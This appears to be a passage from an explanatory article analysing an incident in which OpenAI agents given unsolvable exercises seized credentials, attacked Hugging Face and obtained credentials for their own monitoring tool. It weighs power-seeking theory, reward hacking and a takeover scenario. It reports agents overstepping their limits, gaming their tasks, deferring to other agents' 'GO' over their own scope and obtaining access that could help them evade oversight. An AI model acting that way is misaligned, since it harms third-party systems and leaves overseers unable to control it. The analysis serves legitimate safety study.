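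Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent between them and a reward for each state. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V\**(*s*) is the total reward that the best plan earns from *s* onward. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over many possible reward functions, or goals, so a state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

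Turner and colleagues proved that if the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of everything that follows a second action, then for most goals the first action is at least as likely to be the best choice. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

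Suppose an ordinary account can lead to two final outcomes, administrator rights can lead to 18 others, and an agent's goal is to reach exactly one of the 20. Then 18 of the 20 possible goals require administrator rights, which are useless for the other two.

The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't predict which one a model will end up with after training. An agent that wanted only to solve a feasible exercise in the permitted way would be in the minority that has no use for administrator rights. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment, can see exactly which state it is in, and always chooses the best plan, whereas OpenAI's agents spent days attacking Hugging Face because they were mistaken about how OpenAI scored their work.

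Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to trained models. Turner later argued that reward shouldn't be treated as a trained model's goal, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward and may not produce a planner that pursues reward at all. But Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had extended the result to many decision-makers that don't plan perfectly, provided that changing their settings can redirect them toward different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) showed that in new situations, trained agents would still tend to avoid being shut down if training gives them some goal consistent with the rewards they received. Whether these results apply to a language model depends mainly on whether it has a stable goal in that sense.

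The agents' written reasoning gives the theory some support. OpenAI describes the access they pursued as "instrumentally useful to the collective", which is close to Omohundro's argument. But the agents were reasoning openly about how credentials might help, and a model can do that without any lasting desire for power.

Other evidence fits less well. METR describes an agent that went ahead with one of the group's risky experiments after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". When Hugging Face revoked its keys, the agents METR quotes noted that the credentials had stopped working, then waited or told the others. An agent with a strong drive to keep its access or survive should have behaved differently. The theory could still apply to the group as a whole, but it would then be harder to test.

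### Impossible tasks, effort and prompts

The conditions under which agents overreached help narrow down the possible reasons. Of the 898 exercises, 198 were unsolved, and unsolved exercises made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

This counts against a constant habit, since an agent that takes access regardless of its task should also do so on easy exercises. It fits both the search explanation, because the permitted route had failed, and the training explanation, because probing had been rewarded when ordinary tools didn't work. Agents with easy exercises also finish sooner, so they have less time to find the board and less reason to use it.

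Agents also justified continuing on the grounds that their task was impossible. One recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Pressure from other agents mattered too. Another agent stopped to consider whether it was entitled to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

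OpenAI also found that agents given more reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it allowed them, were more likely to probe their surroundings and eventually join the board. Long reasoning might lead a model to rationalize riskier plans. Agents that reason more might also just have more time to come across the board. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding it in each hour of work, about 5% of agents will have found it after five hours and about 40% after fifty, even if their attitude doesn't change.

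Prompts had the largest reported effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its public products. Instructions also helped in Parkinson and colleagues' office simulations, but much less.

A drop that large fits a default behavior that clear instructions can override, and is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive for power. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the instruction to stay within bounds. A model might also behave better because the set-up looks like a real product with people watching. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary and doesn't say which model it tested.

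Even a low compromise rate can produce many incidents at this scale, and a single agent's leftover key was enough to reopen the store. If 20% of runs led to a compromise under the research prompts, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2%, or 40 compromises in an evaluation with 20,000 agents.

### Outlier or warning

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI mainly attributes it to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. The company still calls the incident a "warning shot".

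The individual parts were not unusual, though their combination may have been. During training in May, agents had met impossible tasks and looked for ways around them. They took control of the package store in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and again in July with two different models. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to make every training task solvable in the intended way, and it makes its models persistent because customers need them to finish long jobs. According to The Decoder, METR collected 44 incidents involving agents from several major developers, though not all the incidents involved taking credentials.

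Reward hacking is also a broad label. An expert quoted in Fortune's article describes it as taking the easiest path regardless of the rules. That description fits an agent that looks up an answer better than it fits the takeover of a cluster, which was difficult.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is far more alarmed, though she speaks for herself rather than METR. She wrote in August that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about six months, agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. These agents could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work.

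The events of 19 July make this scenario somewhat more plausible, because agents on one model picked up a key that agents on another had stolen, and agents obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. But the agents were still far from carrying the scenario out. OpenAI reports no use of the monitoring credentials, and the tool had already raised an alert. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. "More than halfway" is a judgement about how quickly scale, cooperation and ambition are growing, and nobody has a way to measure how close the scenario is.

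Outside experts disagreed about whether to call the agents "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word. He said the system had cheated to do something OpenAI had asked it to do. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepted the word for behaviour that goes far beyond what a developer intended, as long as the word doesn't imply that the model developed malicious goals.

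Woodward and Hobbhahn were both discussing the attack on Hugging Face, apparently before OpenAI and METR published their reports in August. Woodward's description fits an agent that breaks in to find its own answer, but it fits less well the agents that had set their own tasks aside to gather credentials for others, which nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do. Hobbhahn's definition covers both kinds of agent, but it doesn't distinguish between an agent that searched too widely and one that had learned to value access for its own sake.

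What a developer should fix depends on which explanation is right. If the agents were only searching, giving them solvable tasks and an acceptable way to give up would remove much of the problem. If training taught them to probe, the developer also has to change what it rewards. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely, which would help under any of the explanations. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone won't be enough as agents become more capable.
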